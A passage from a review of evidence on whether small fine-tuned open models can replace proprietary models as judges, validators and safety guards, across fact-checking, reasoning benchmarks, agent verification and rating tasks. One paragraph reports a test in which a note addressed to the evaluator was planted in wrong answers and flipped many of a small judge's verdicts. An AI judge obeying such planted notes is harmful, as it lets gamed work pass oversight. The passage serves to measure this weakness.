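The 95% interval for the combined checker was about two points wide on the full test, so most of these systems are effectively tied. The open model Clef scores too close to the frontier model to separate the two, but at 27 billion parameters it is over three times the size of a small model. Nimble-v4, the nearest in size to a small model, is about two points behind the frontier model. Rao and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model would rank slightly above Nimble-v4, but it had the advantage of training on the benchmark's own development set.

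Models with similar average scores can make different errors. In the sample, the frontier model accepted 80% of the supported claims and 21% of the unsupported ones, while one of the two decision models in the combined checker accepted 90% and 32%. If 80% of the claims in a pool are supported, the purity of the accepted claims would be 94% for the frontier model and 92% for the decision model, but the frontier model would discard twice as many supported claims. A developer could make the decision model stricter by raising its threshold, so a fair comparison for filtering would test both models at the same purity or the same recall.

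The frontier model's clearest advantage was on summaries of full-length news articles, where it scored 75.0 and the six decision models in the table scored between 64 and 68. Only 57 claims in that dataset are unsupported, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The typical error was one wrong detail in an otherwise accurate summary. The combined checker got 15 of these items right that the decision model got wrong, eight of them because it checked the summary one sentence at a time. Splitting long texts into single claims may help a small validator in the same way.

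### When the judge has to solve the problem

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on hard questions in academic subjects, logic, mathematics and programming. Unlike in fact-checking, the judges had no document containing the answer. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and a correct answer was paired with an incorrect one. Because both came from the same model, their style gave little indication of which was correct. Each judge saw the 350 pairs in both orders and got no credit if its choice changed with the order.

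The small trained judges of the time did badly. JudgeLM-7B scored 25%, the same as independent guessing would under this rule, and the 7-billion-parameter version of Prometheus 2 scored 35%. The best small judge was an 8-billion-parameter Llama, which scored 53% after training by the AI company Skywork, up from 41% before. GPT-4o scored 57%, and o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, scored 81% at its highest setting.

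Small reward models looked better. One with 8 billion parameters scored 62%, close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 64%. However, the scoring rule favoured reward models. They rate each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't change their choice, and guessing would have earned them 50%.

Tan and colleagues also had four of the prompted models solve the questions directly, and each model's score was close to its score as a judge. GPT-4o solved 55% of the questions and judged 57% of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 65% and judged 64% correctly. Judging these answers therefore seems to have depended mostly on being able to solve the problem. Programming was an exception, with Claude solving 88% of the questions but judging only 64% of the pairs correctly.

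These results are now out of date. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested current models on the same pairs in November 2026. The table averages accuracy over the two orders, so guessing scores 50% and the figures aren't directly comparable with the older ones.

| Judge | Accuracy on JudgeBench |
|---|---|
| Kev-4B, an open decision model | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, immediate verdict | 65.6% |
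| Qwen3.5-4B, reasoning first | 84.0% |
| GPT-5.6, immediate verdict | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning first | 93.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning first | 94.7% |

The first three rows are the most useful to a developer because they compare models of the same size. Kev-4B, which was trained to give quick verdicts, scored only one point higher than an ordinary Qwen model that also answered immediately. Letting the Qwen model reason first raised its score by 18 points, level with GPT-5.6 answering immediately. Subramanian concludes that the small decision model falls short mainly because it doesn't reason, rather than because it is small.

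That seems right for most of the gap, but not all of it. With both models reasoning, GPT-5.6 was still nine points ahead. The small model also took a median of 117 seconds per judgement on a laptop when reasoning, compared with 0.7 seconds for Kev-4B. Subramanian limited its reasoning to about 4,000 tokens and tested it in only one order. On the benchmarks where it reasoned, the model had to be cut off and made to answer in 26% to 63% of cases.

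A validator that has to solve each exam question is an exception to the earlier advice to start with a classification layer, because it probably needs to learn to work through the question before giving a verdict. Its training also has to cover the kind of reasoning the task requires. Rao and colleagues' fact-checker writes an explanation for every claim, but it was trained on claims that mostly required matching a statement to a passage. They tested it on 2,634 claims that required arithmetic, such as a total that the document doesn't state. It scored 52.2%, where guessing earns 50%, even though the document contained every number needed. Adding about 400 arithmetic claims and 600 scientific ones to the training data raised the score to 61.0%.

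*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared Jev with 16 other judges, and its results point to the same divide. Jev came within three points of GPT-6 wherever the verdict was evident from the text, but fell behind in mathematics, programming and logic, where the verdict had to be worked out. Jev's confidence was a good indicator of which kind of item it was judging. When Li and colleagues accepted Jev's confident verdicts and sent the rest to a reasoning judge, the combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone on 1,610 pairs.

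A small open model may be less suited to this arrangement, which requires the model to recognise its own likely errors. Subramanian measured how often a judge was less confident in a wrong verdict than in a right one; chance would give 50%. Across the tests, the figure was 71% to 90% for Jev and another strong decision model, but 63% to 81% for Kev-4B.

### When the judge has a reference answer

A trusted answer can make up for much of a judge model's missing knowledge. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial professionals write 160 difficult questions with reference answers. They added 40 questions in mathematics and reasoning, and had experts mark 1,200 responses from language models as correct or incorrect. Prompted judge models then marked the same responses. The judges also answered the questions themselves, so the team could separate the questions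 each judge could answer from those it couldn't.

The table shows each judge's agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Judge | Could it answer the question? | No reference | Expert's reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 0.08 | 0.56 |

Without a reference answer, both judges did little better than chance on questions they couldn't answer themselves. When only the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had reference answers, it agreed with the experts more than GPT-4o did. These models are from 2024 and weren't trained as validators, but current results show a similar effect. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 write one reference answer per question, then asked the decision models whether a response's final answer agreed with it. This raised Kev-4B's accuracy on JudgeBench from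 66.6% to 88.0%. Eleven of the 14 decision models reached at least 90%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the accuracy of GPT-5.6 with reasoning.

GPT-5.6 had solved the problems for the small models, so this isn't quite a victory over it. The small model only compares each response with the reference, though that can still be most of the work when a generator produces many responses to one question. In another of Subramanian's tests, judges had to pick a correct response from 16. Kev-4B succeeded 87% of the time with the reference, and GPT-5.6 succeeded 91% of the time by reasoning about the responses itself. That difference could be due to chance.

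The reference has to be right. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for an existing benchmark and found that 15 were wrong or contained invalid reasoning. When they gave judges references with deliberate mistakes, average agreement with the experts was 0.21, compared with 0.46 on the same questions with no reference. References from GPT-4o worked nearly as well as the experts' own (0.61 compared with 0.69) once people had confirmed that they were correct. A developer can therefore have a proprietary model draft the references, as long as somebody checks them.

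A lecturer's answer key is a natural reference for marking students' answers. A key is less useful for deciding whether a machine-written exam question is valid, because the key itself may be wrong. To catch that fault, the validator has to solve the question.

Small models may need little or no training to check an answer when they are given the correct one. *SLMJury* tested 16 open models of up to 14 billion parameters as judges of other models' solutions, always supplying the correct answer. Each score below is an average across eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning, using the better of a quick and a reasoned verdict.

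| Untrained judge | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 14B | 89.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8B | 88.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4B | 87.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7B | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6B | 76.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1B | 65.5% |

The judges' accuracy falls by less than four points as their size drops from 14 billion to 1.7 billion parameters, and falls steeply below that. These accuracy figures are less impressive than they look because many of the solutions being judged were correct. On one set of school mathematics problems, the two models that wrote the solutions were right 95% and 82% of the time, so a judge that accepted everything would have scored about 89%. All the judges were open models, so the test doesn't show how far ahead a proprietary judge would have been.

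Reasoning sometimes helped judges even when they were given the answer. It raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71% to 95% on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. In mathematics, where the judge mostly has to compare two numbers, most judges did better with a quick verdict.

With training, the model can be smaller still, like Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' answer-checking encoder. Written rules are an alternative to training. In *VerifiedLab*, Yao, Dong and colleagues (2026) had ten open models decide whether values extracted from papers on solar cells matched a reference. Without rules, the most common mistake was rejecting a correct value because it used different units or another name for the same chemical. In three of the four model families, the smaller model with written rules for deciding when two values are equivalent did better than the larger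 one without them.

The verdicts used as the standard came from one proprietary model, so some of the improvement may come from matching that model's tendencies. However, experts audited the model and almost always agreed with its verdicts. The rules didn't help two models that mainly erred by accepting wrong values. In a validator, this error matters more than rejecting correct values, because it lets invalid items into the dataset. Training on labelled near-misses would probably reduce it more than a longer list of acceptable variations would.

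### Checking the work of agents

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, such as retrieving account data and updating a savings report, so checking their work often means finding the evidence before judging it. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of checking such work on 100 recorded runs of a personal assistant. People had marked 2,586 criteria for these runs as met or unmet, such as whether the total in a saved report matched the retrieved account data.

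All five verifiers used the same underlying model in each comparison. The table gives their F1 at finding unmet criteria when that model was GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest one tested. About 30% of the criteria were unmet, so marking every criterion as unmet would give an F1 of roughly 0.46.

| Verifier | What it could inspect besides the agent's final response | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sauron, the team's own | final files and data, record of the agent's actions | 0.96 |
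| Gandalf | final files and data | 0.92 |
| Archipelago | files the agent had changed | 0.92 |
| Autorubric | nothing | 0.65 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | final files and data, record of the agent's actions | 0.52 |

The best score is about as high as the labels allow, since two human annotators working independently agreed on 95% of the criteria before a third resolved their disagreements. Sauron's verdicts differed from the final labels on 65 criteria, and in 48 of those cases its verdict was based on a stricter interpretation of the criterion than the annotators used.

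Access to evidence mattered a great deal. Autorubric, which relied on the agent's own account of its actions, scored 0.65, while Sauron scored 0.96 with the same model. In a separate test, Sauron's F1 fell by 0.15 without access to the record of actions. But access alone wasn't enough, as Agent-as-a-Judge's score shows. It could inspect the same kinds of evidence as Sauron but followed a fixed sequence of steps instead of deciding what to look for next.

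The team tested eight underlying models, seven of them proprietary and the other the large open model Kimi K3. They didn't test a small fine-tuned validator, so the results give a benchmark for one but don't show that it would do worse. Matching those results would be hard, because the verifier has to choose where to search in a long record, remember what it has found and notice when two sources conflict. Fine-tuning on a few thousand labelled verdicts would teach it little of that.

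Small models may also be easier to mislead. In each pair of answers, Subramanian added a note to the wrong one, addressed to the evaluator. The note reversed 32% of Kev-4B's correct verdicts, compared with at most 2.3% for the proprietary judges. Some decision models resisted it as well as the proprietary judges did. A developer should test a small validator for this weakness before using it to judge an agent that is rewarded for passing.

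One step in Sauron's procedure does resemble the tasks that small models do well. The model that searches the record proposes specific claims, such as that a report attributes February's overspending to one-off purchases. A separate call, given only the claim and the passage it cites, then decides whether the passage fully supports the claim. Removing this check lowered F1 by 0.03. Sanayei and colleagues used the same large model for both steps, but MiniCheck and its successors were trained to do this kind of check, so a small trained fact-checker could plausibly take it over while a larger model does the searching.

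## Do fine-tuned open models win at applying a human standard of quality or safety?

Small open models trained on one group's labels usually match that group's judgments better than prompted proprietary models do. Much of the advantage seems to come from learning how the group uses its rating scale and where it sets its cutoff, and a general model can learn some of that from more detailed instructions. When the standard changes from one request to the next, large proprietary models do much better.

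Careful people would mostly agree on whether a claim follows from a document. Whether a chatbot's reply is concise or a comment is toxic depends more on the standard a particular group has set. A validator that agrees with that group more often than another model does may be better at judging, or it may just have learned the group's habits, such as rejecting every exam question that mentions a figure.

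### Scoring answers about a prison service

Wang and Lee (2026), in *More Human, More Efficient*, report a large win for a very small model. They had seven small open models answer 97 questions about pages on the Singapore Prison Service's website. Expert annotators scored the answers from −2 to 2 on six qualities, including clarity, accuracy and conciseness, and each answer received two sets of scores. Wang and Lee then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, to write the six scores. The table shows how well each model agreed with the annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

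| Model | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned with extra rewritten examples | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned without them | 0.44 |
| GPT-5-mini, plain prompt | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.2, plain prompt | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 0.20 |
| GPT-5-nano, plain prompt | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.2, optimised prompt with examples | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o, optimised prompt with examples | 0.01 |

The lead over the best GPT model is 0.33, although the paper's abstract gives 0.23. Both figures are probably too high. To get more training data, Wang and Lee reworded the instructions, changed the order of the question, context and answer, and masked some words. They set aside a tenth of the data for testing only after making these variants, so versions of the same answer may be in both the training and test sets. The model trained without the variants scored 0.44, which is probably closer to how the method would do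 on new answers. Even that score could be too high if the seven answers to a question were divided between the two sets.

The baselines also look weak. Optimising a prompt on labelled data should rarely make a model perform much worse than it does with a plain prompt. Here it cut GPT-5.2's alpha from 0.21 to 0.05, which suggests a fault in the search or in how the software parsed the answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well GPT-5.2 can do with labelled examples.

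Part of the small model's advantage may come from how it uses the scale. Under the written rubric, an answer with "minimal omissions" scores 1 for completeness and one with "no omissions" scores 2. The rubric doesn't specify how generous these annotators were with 2s, but a model can learn this from several hundred scored answers.

Wang and Lee repeated the method on GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments that people had labelled by emotion. The fine-tuned model labelled 81.6% of comments correctly, compared with 51.8% for GPT-5-nano, the most accurate of the GPT models. Its macro-F1 was 0.64, and the best GPT score was 0.41. Fine-tuning without the variants still gave about 79% accuracy, so leaked copies explain little of this gap.

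### Together AI's win over GPT-5.2

Together AI's *Fine-tuning open LLM judges to outperform GPT-5.2* (2026) describes a much closer contest. The company sells access to open models and fine-tunes them for customers, so it had an interest in the outcome. It used 297 items from RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a judge should prefer the response people chose over one they rejected. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and there were many ties because judges often changed their choice when the order changed. These are the results before any fine-tuning.

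| Judge | Preferred the chosen response | Preferred the rejected response | Tie | Score | Right when it decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 186 | 63 | 48 | 62.6% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 183 | 43 | 71 | 61.6% | 81% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 172 | 57 | 68 | 57.9% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 149 | 54 | 94 | 50.2% | 73% |

Fine-tuning raised gpt-oss 120B to 62.6%, or 186 correct, three more than GPT-5.2. That gap cannot be statistically significant on McNemar's test. Even if the two judges had differed on only those three items, the statistic would be 3.0, below the threshold of 3.84. Qwen3 235B scored 62.6% without fine-tuning, and fell to 61.3% after Together AI tuned it.

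The ranking also depends on how the score treats ties. Together AI counted them as failures, which penalised GPT-5.2 for its 71 ties. Excluding ties, GPT-5.2 was right 81% of the time, more often than any untuned open model. If a tie earned half a point, GPT-5.2 would score 73.6%, Qwen3 235B 70.7% and the untuned gpt-oss 120B 69.4%. Half a point seems reasonable for a filter, because a developer can send ties to a person for review, while wrong verdicts go straight into the dataset.

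Together AI trained the judge with direct preference optimisation on 5,407 pairs. In the example it gives, the input is a user's question and the two outputs are a good and a bad answer. The model was therefore learning to write the better answer rather than to compare two answers and give a verdict, which is unusual for a judge. Training on labelled verdicts might have helped more. The model also has 120 billion parameters, 15 times as many as an 8-billion-parameter validator, so the result is weak evidence about small models.

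Smaller general-purpose judges have also done well in their developers' own tests. Atla reported that Selene Mini, with 8 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o-mini on average across 11 benchmarks and beat GPT-4o on the original RewardBench. Flow AI reported that Flow Judge, with 3.8 billion parameters, performed about as well as much larger models. Both developers compared their judges with models from 2024 or earlier. But Patel and colleagues got mixed results when they used Flow Judge for filtering. Huang and colleagues found that trained judges tend to do badly outside the kind of task they were trained on, which is a particular risk for a judge sold as general-purpose.

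### Safety classifiers

A safety classifier, often called a guard, decides whether a request or a reply breaks a safety policy. By 2024, small guards matched GPT-4 on several benchmarks. *SORRY-Bench*, which introduced a collection of unsafe requests, gathered over 7,000 human judgements and found that fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models were about as accurate as GPT-4-class ones. WildGuard, another 7-billion-parameter model, matched GPT-4 and sometimes beat it. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports that the 13-billion-parameter classifier for HarmBench, a test of whether attacks can make models misbehave, was trained on GPT-4's annotations. That classifier therefore learned GPT-4's standard at least as much as a human one.

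*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) is a newer comparison of GPT models with four guard models, using about 200 items from each of seven public benchmarks. Half the items were harmful. GPT-5.4 mini flagged 9.7% of the harmless items and missed 19.4% of the harmful ones. GPT-4.1 mini flagged 5.7% and missed 24.9%. Two of the guard models missed far more. Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) missed 34.5%, and ShieldGemma (9 billion) missed 50.2%. The comparison is slightly uneven because Hu left a benchmark of everyday moral judgements out of the guard models' averages but not the GPT models'.

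Llama Guard 3 is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, which Hu also tested with only a prompt. The prompted model flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. Llama Guard 3, like the other three guards, had a false-alarm rate below 33%, the average for the prompted open models. Fine-tuning therefore greatly reduced false alarms, but it also made the model miss about four times as much harmful content. Neither version balanced false alarms against misses as well as the GPT models did.

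A guard model's benchmark score is hard to interpret when the benchmark covers harms that the guard's policy doesn't. ShieldGemma was trained to apply a policy covering only four types of harm, and it missed most of the harmful items in a benchmark covering 14. Many of those verdicts would be correct under its own policy, so a developer with exactly that policy might be satisfied with ShieldGemma despite its poor result.

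Newer guard models can take the policy as an input. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer a yes-or-no question about a text or image, such as whether it promotes violence. It paired the same harmful text with a question about its own category and another about a neighbouring one, so the model had to learn the difference instead of answering "yes" to any harmful text. A developer training a validator could do the same with exam questions, pairing one that has two correct options with "Are two options correct?" and "Is a diagram missing?".

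Calvi and colleagues trained a guard model on 54 million examples from datasets that disagreed about borderline content. They therefore added an instruction to each dataset telling the model to be strict, moderate or lenient, which let it match the strictness of the labels. The resulting guard had an average F1 of 84.9% on text safety benchmarks, the same as an open guard with 20 billion parameters. On a set of categories that differed from those in training, it scored 91.3%, while the larger guard scored 94.1%. They did not compare it with any proprietary model.

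Small guards may do well on the standard benchmarks partly because the items are easy. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) found that a small classifier giving an immediate verdict performed about as well as a far larger guard that reasoned first. It suggests that either the benchmarks are too easy for reasoning to help or nobody has yet shown that moderation needs reasoning.

Harder policies gave a very different result. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,000 detailed policies for 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots. A typical policy had 16 to 33 rules. Some rules stood alone, others had exceptions and conditions, and the hardest used invented concepts defined in the policy. In the version of the test below, each model judged one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already picked out. A conversation counted as correct only if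 the model identified every broken rule and no others.

| Type of policy | GPT-5.5 | GPT-OSS-Safeguard (20B) | FlexGuard (8B) | DynaGuard (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 47.8% | 37.5% | 26.7% | 6.5% |
| Rules with exceptions and conditions | 51.5% | 28.4% | 6.2% | 0.0% |
| Rules that use invented concepts | 12.1% | 5.2% | 1.4% | 0.1% |

The gap per verdict is smaller than the gap between these scores, because one wrong verdict makes the whole conversation count as wrong. With about 16 independent rules in each policy, scores of 47.8% and 26.7% correspond to about 95% and 92% accuracy on individual rules. The policies in the second row have about 29 rules each, and the corresponding accuracies are about 98% for GPT-5.5 and 91% for FlexGuard.

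The labels may favour GPT-5.5. Frontier models, including its predecessor GPT-5.4, wrote the policies and decided the labels by majority vote, though experts who reviewed a sample agreed with over 90% of the labels. A shared bias could explain a few points per verdict, but it is less likely to explain why adding exceptions lowered FlexGuard's performance so sharply and not GPT-5.5's. An organisation that rewrites its policy every month, or applies a different one for each customer, would therefore probably do better with a large prompted model than with a small guard.

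### Decision gates

*Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) studied decision gates, points in a program where a model picks one of several options and the software acts on the choice without asking a person. A validator that filters a dataset is a gate with two options. Rafe and Das compared Jev, the only proprietary model in the study, with DeBERTa-v3-large, an encoder with under half a billion parameters that they fine-tuned separately for each task. Jev received descriptions of the options but no labelled examples.

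| Task | Who or what supplied the labels | Fine-tuned DeBERTa | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business workflow decisions | a language model | 79.3% | 73.2% |
| Sorting requests into 150 intents | the dataset's intent tags | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Sorting banking queries into 77 intents | people | 95.0% | 82.1% |
| Politeness of a request | the original dataset | 72.9% | 65.7% |
| Emotion in social media posts | hashtags | 93.8% | 50.4% |
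| Emotion in Reddit comments | agreement among raters | 75.6% | 60.4% |
| Whether a discussion will turn into a personal attack | the original dataset | 59.2% | 55.8% |
| Whether a participant holds power | the original dataset | 58.6% | 60.8% |

DeBERTa was ahead on seven of the eight tasks, though the models did not differ significantly on the last two. These are strong results for a model that costs little to run, but they are less convincing as evidence of better judgement because of where some of the labels came from.

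The largest gap, 43 points, is on emotion labels taken from the hashtags people added to their own posts. Someone may add a sad hashtag to a cheerful post as a joke, or choose one of several that would fit. A model trained on thousands of such posts can learn which words tend to appear with each hashtag, while Jev has only the names and descriptions of the emotions.

The study also tested decider-2b, an open decision model with 1.9 billion parameters whose training data included posts from the same hashtag collection. It scored 80.3% on the hashtag test, 30 points above Jev, and did just as well on posts that were not in its training data, so it hadn't just memorised them. On the Reddit comments, which raters had labelled, it scored 61.8% and Jev 60.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Rafe and Das conclude that decider-2b had learned the hashtag collection's way of labelling rather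 than a general skill at recognising emotion.

DeBERTa's lead also shrank on the Reddit comments, from 43 points to 15, even though it had trained on labels from that dataset too. The remaining lead is still large, and part of it probably reflects skill at the task. But some of it could come from learning the raters' conventions, since the training and test labels came from the same project.

The workflow test measures imitation even more directly, because its labels are the consensus of three answers from a language model of about 4 billion parameters. According to the dataset's documentation, a new answer from that model matches the consensus of its other answers 73.5% of the time. Jev matched the labels about as often, and DeBERTa matched them more often. DeBERTa had become very good at predicting what the small model would usually decide, which may differ from what a competent accountant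 or security analyst would decide.

Some of the gap also comes from the choice of proprietary model. Gemma 4 31B, an open model that Rafe and Das used without further training, scored 94.2% on the 150 intents, statistically indistinguishable from DeBERTa's 95.3%. A proprietary model stronger than Jev might also match DeBERTa.

Fine-tuning that isn't task-specific helps on only some tasks. Kev-9B, an open model fine-tuned to make decisions in general, scored about 15 points higher than its base model on the workflow test and 12 points higher on the 150 intents. It was no better at predicting personal attacks or identifying who holds power. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) similarly found that fine-tuning improved decision models only on particular tasks.

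Rafe and Das also found that Jev relied heavily on the names of the options, which matters for validators with yes-or-no outputs. When they swapped the names of two options but kept the descriptions fixed, so that "yes" was attached to the description that meant no, about half of Jev's answers on the workflow test reversed. The four larger open decision models changed only 4% to 7% of their answers. Naming the options with neutral codes almost removed the problem for Jev, so a fair comparison should either use such codes or check that the names match the descriptions.

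### Learning a group's rating scale

A language model converts each token of its prompt into a vector, a list of numbers. Soft prompt tuning adds vectors in front of the prompt and trains only those, leaving the model unchanged. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026) used 32 such vectors. For Llama 3.1 8B, each vector contains 4,096 numbers, so training adjusts 131,072 parameters. A developer can store a separate set for each standard.

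The training data consisted of 9,615 chatbot replies from online-shopping conversations. Three people had rated each reply from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation (how well it suited the customer). On 1,941 other replies, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model with trained vectors agreed with the average human rating better than GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra did on all three qualities. Even a 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model beat both GPT models on personalisation.

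However, the GPT models got only a short rubric, while the human raters followed a longer guideline. The toxicity results show how much this can matter. On this scale, 5 means harmless and 1 means strongly toxic, the opposite of what its name suggests. Llama 3.1 8B often applied the scale backwards, and its agreement with the raters improved in steps as this and other errors in interpretation were corrected.

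| Llama 3.1 8B rating toxicity | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Short rubric | −0.54 |
| Short rubric, with the model's scores reversed afterwards | 0.39 |
| Full guideline | 0.64 |
| Short rubric and trained vectors | 0.75 |

Most of the improvement came from the guideline, which fits on a page. For the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, the guideline alone raised alpha for toxicity from −0.40 to 0.76. The GPT models may not have misread the scale, so they may have had less to gain, but Janusko and colleagues didn't test them with the guideline. However, the trained vectors gave better agreement than the guideline for every model and quality, and the guideline sometimes reduced agreement for bias and personalisation.

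The vectors could also replace the rubric. Janusko and colleagues trained another set without written instructions, and the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model did slightly better than with the rubric, though a change in how they read its answers may explain the small gain. The model had learned from labelled examples what to rate, which end of the scale was good, and how these raters used the points in between.

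To see whether this carried over to other people's ratings, the researchers tested the toxicity vectors on 940 statements from ToxiGen, a dataset about hostility towards social groups. Three of the four models had a negative alpha without the vectors, and the best model reached 0.62 with them. The researchers had reversed ToxiGen's scale to match their own, so some of this improvement may again come from the vectors indicating which end of the scale means harmless. They conclude that their experiments cannot separate knowledge of the task from the annotators' behaviour.

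### Better judgement or closer imitation?

The evidence that fine-tuned models imitate their labels is stronger than the evidence that they become better judges, though imitation doesn't explain everything. A fine-tuned model's 30-point lead disappeared when the labels came from raters instead of hashtags. On toxicity, giving Llama a guideline produced most of the improvement that training did. Guards trained on existing policies fell far behind GPT-5.5 when the rules had exceptions. If training had simply made these models better judges, they should have kept more of their advantage in each case.

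The trained vectors beat the full guideline on every quality. A guideline can't list every borderline case, and people often learn a standard better from examples than from a description. Learning to recognise the cases the guideline was meant to cover is useful, even if the model's accuracy falls when the raters change.

None of these wins came against one of the strongest proprietary models of late 2026 given the raters' full guideline, labelled examples and time to reason. The proprietary models were mostly small or fast ones with short prompts. Many developers would use them this way, but it isn't the best that proprietary models can do. Errors shared by the training and test labels also favour the fine-tuned model.

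Imitation is still useful when the group's decisions are the standard. If a university has decided that its exams will not use double negatives, a validator that enforces the rule consistently works as intended. Imitation becomes a problem when the labels stand in for something else, such as whether students can understand the question. The validator then also learns any mistakes the labellers made about what confuses students, and repeating those mistakes counts as success on the usual test.

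A developer can measure how much of a validator's lead comes from learning its labelers' habits by getting labels from people who had no part in making the training data. Suppose a validator agrees with its own university's lecturers on 90% of new questions, while a proprietary judge given the full guidelines agrees on 84%. Lecturers elsewhere then label the same questions using only the written criterion, and the validator agrees with them on 82% and the judge on 84%. The first university should probably still choose the validator, provided its lecturers stand by the decisions on which they differ from the others. A company selling question banks to many universities should probably choose the proprietary judge.

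## How long does an advantage last, and does it repay the cost?

A validator can lose accuracy within months if a better generator replaces the one whose output it was trained on. But in the most detailed test so far, outdated validators were still much more accurate than the same models without fine-tuning. The financial advantage has faded faster. At early 2026 prices, a validator that replaced GPT-4o would repay the cost of 1,000 human labels after roughly 800,000 checks. If it replaced one of the cheapest proprietary models of late 2026, that would take tens of millions of checks. For most projects, accuracy, privacy and control over the model are now better reasons to train a validator than cheaper checks.

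### When a better generator arrives

A judge's input can change when the questions change or when a different model answers them. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested these two changes separately in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using about 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems with known answers. Nine open models each answered every problem 20 times. The four weaker models, released between June and October 2024, solved 17% to 26% of the problems. The five stronger ones, released between September 2024 and March 2025, solved 42% to 50%.

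As in JudgeBench, each item paired a right and a wrong answer from the same model, and a judge had to pick the right one in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. The team trained three base models with three recipes: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimisation (DPO), and both losses combined. They trained one version of each judge on the weaker models' answers and another on the stronger models' answers to the same questions. The table shows changes in percentage points on new questions.

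| Base model | Training | Loss when judging stronger models | Gain on stronger models from retraining | Change on weaker models from retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | −4.1 | +0.3 | −1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | both | −3.2 | +4.0 | −0.9 |
| Ministral-8B | SFT | −4.0 | +2.0 | −3.3 |
| Ministral-8B | DPO | −1.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 |
| Ministral-8B | both | −3.5 | +7.6 | +2.1 |
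| Mistral-24B | SFT | −0.9 | +1.1 | −1.6 |
| Mistral-24B | DPO | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 |
| Mistral-24B | both | −6.2 | +5.9 | −2.9 |

Every judge trained on the weaker models did worse on the stronger ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. The untrained base models also lost 2.7 to 4.7 points, and the average loss was about 3.5 points with or without training. Stronger generators make mistakes that are harder to spot, as Zhou and colleagues also found, and this may explain much of the drop. Singh and colleagues treat the drop in their results as a failure to generalise.

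Retraining on the stronger models' answers still helped every judge, by 4.1 points on average. Eight of the nine retrained judges did better on the stronger models' answers than on the weaker models' answers, the reverse of the pattern before retraining. The original judges had therefore missed something they could have learned from newer answers.

Outdated judges, trained on the weaker models' answers, still beat their own base models by 6 to 28 points on the stronger models' answers. The study included no proprietary judges, but a prompted one would probably be less accurate on the newer answers too. If so, a validator's lead over it would shrink by less than the validator's accuracy fell.

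The last column shows that retraining changed judges' scores on the weaker models by between −3.3 and +2.1 points. Anyone who still has to check output from an older generator can therefore usually use the new validator for that too, instead of keeping the old one.

Updating the old judges worked less well than training new ones from scratch. The team gave the three DPO judges trained on weaker models' answers one pass through the stronger models' answers. Accuracy on the stronger models' answers rose by 3.3 points for Llama and 0.7 for Mistral, and did not change for Ministral. All three remained 3.7 to 4.3 points below judges trained from scratch on the newer answers. These scores contradict the paper's conclusion that the benefit of starting from scratch largely disappears. However, the judges trained from scratch had three passes through the new data, so a longer update might have closed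 some of the gap.

New questions lowered the trained judges' scores more than new generators did. In 17 of 18 comparisons, the judges scored lower on new questions than on new answers to questions from their training data, by as much as 10.2 points. The untrained models scored about the same on both sets, so the new questions weren't simply harder. Mistral-24B had the largest drops, perhaps because a larger model memorises more. A university whose courses change every year should expect the lower scores found on new questions.

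The effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields. Judges lost 0.1 to 1.8 points on the stronger models and gained 1.3 to 4.4 from retraining. Neither set of figures necessarily applies to another task, but both are reasons to retest the validator whenever the generator changes.

### When the task changes

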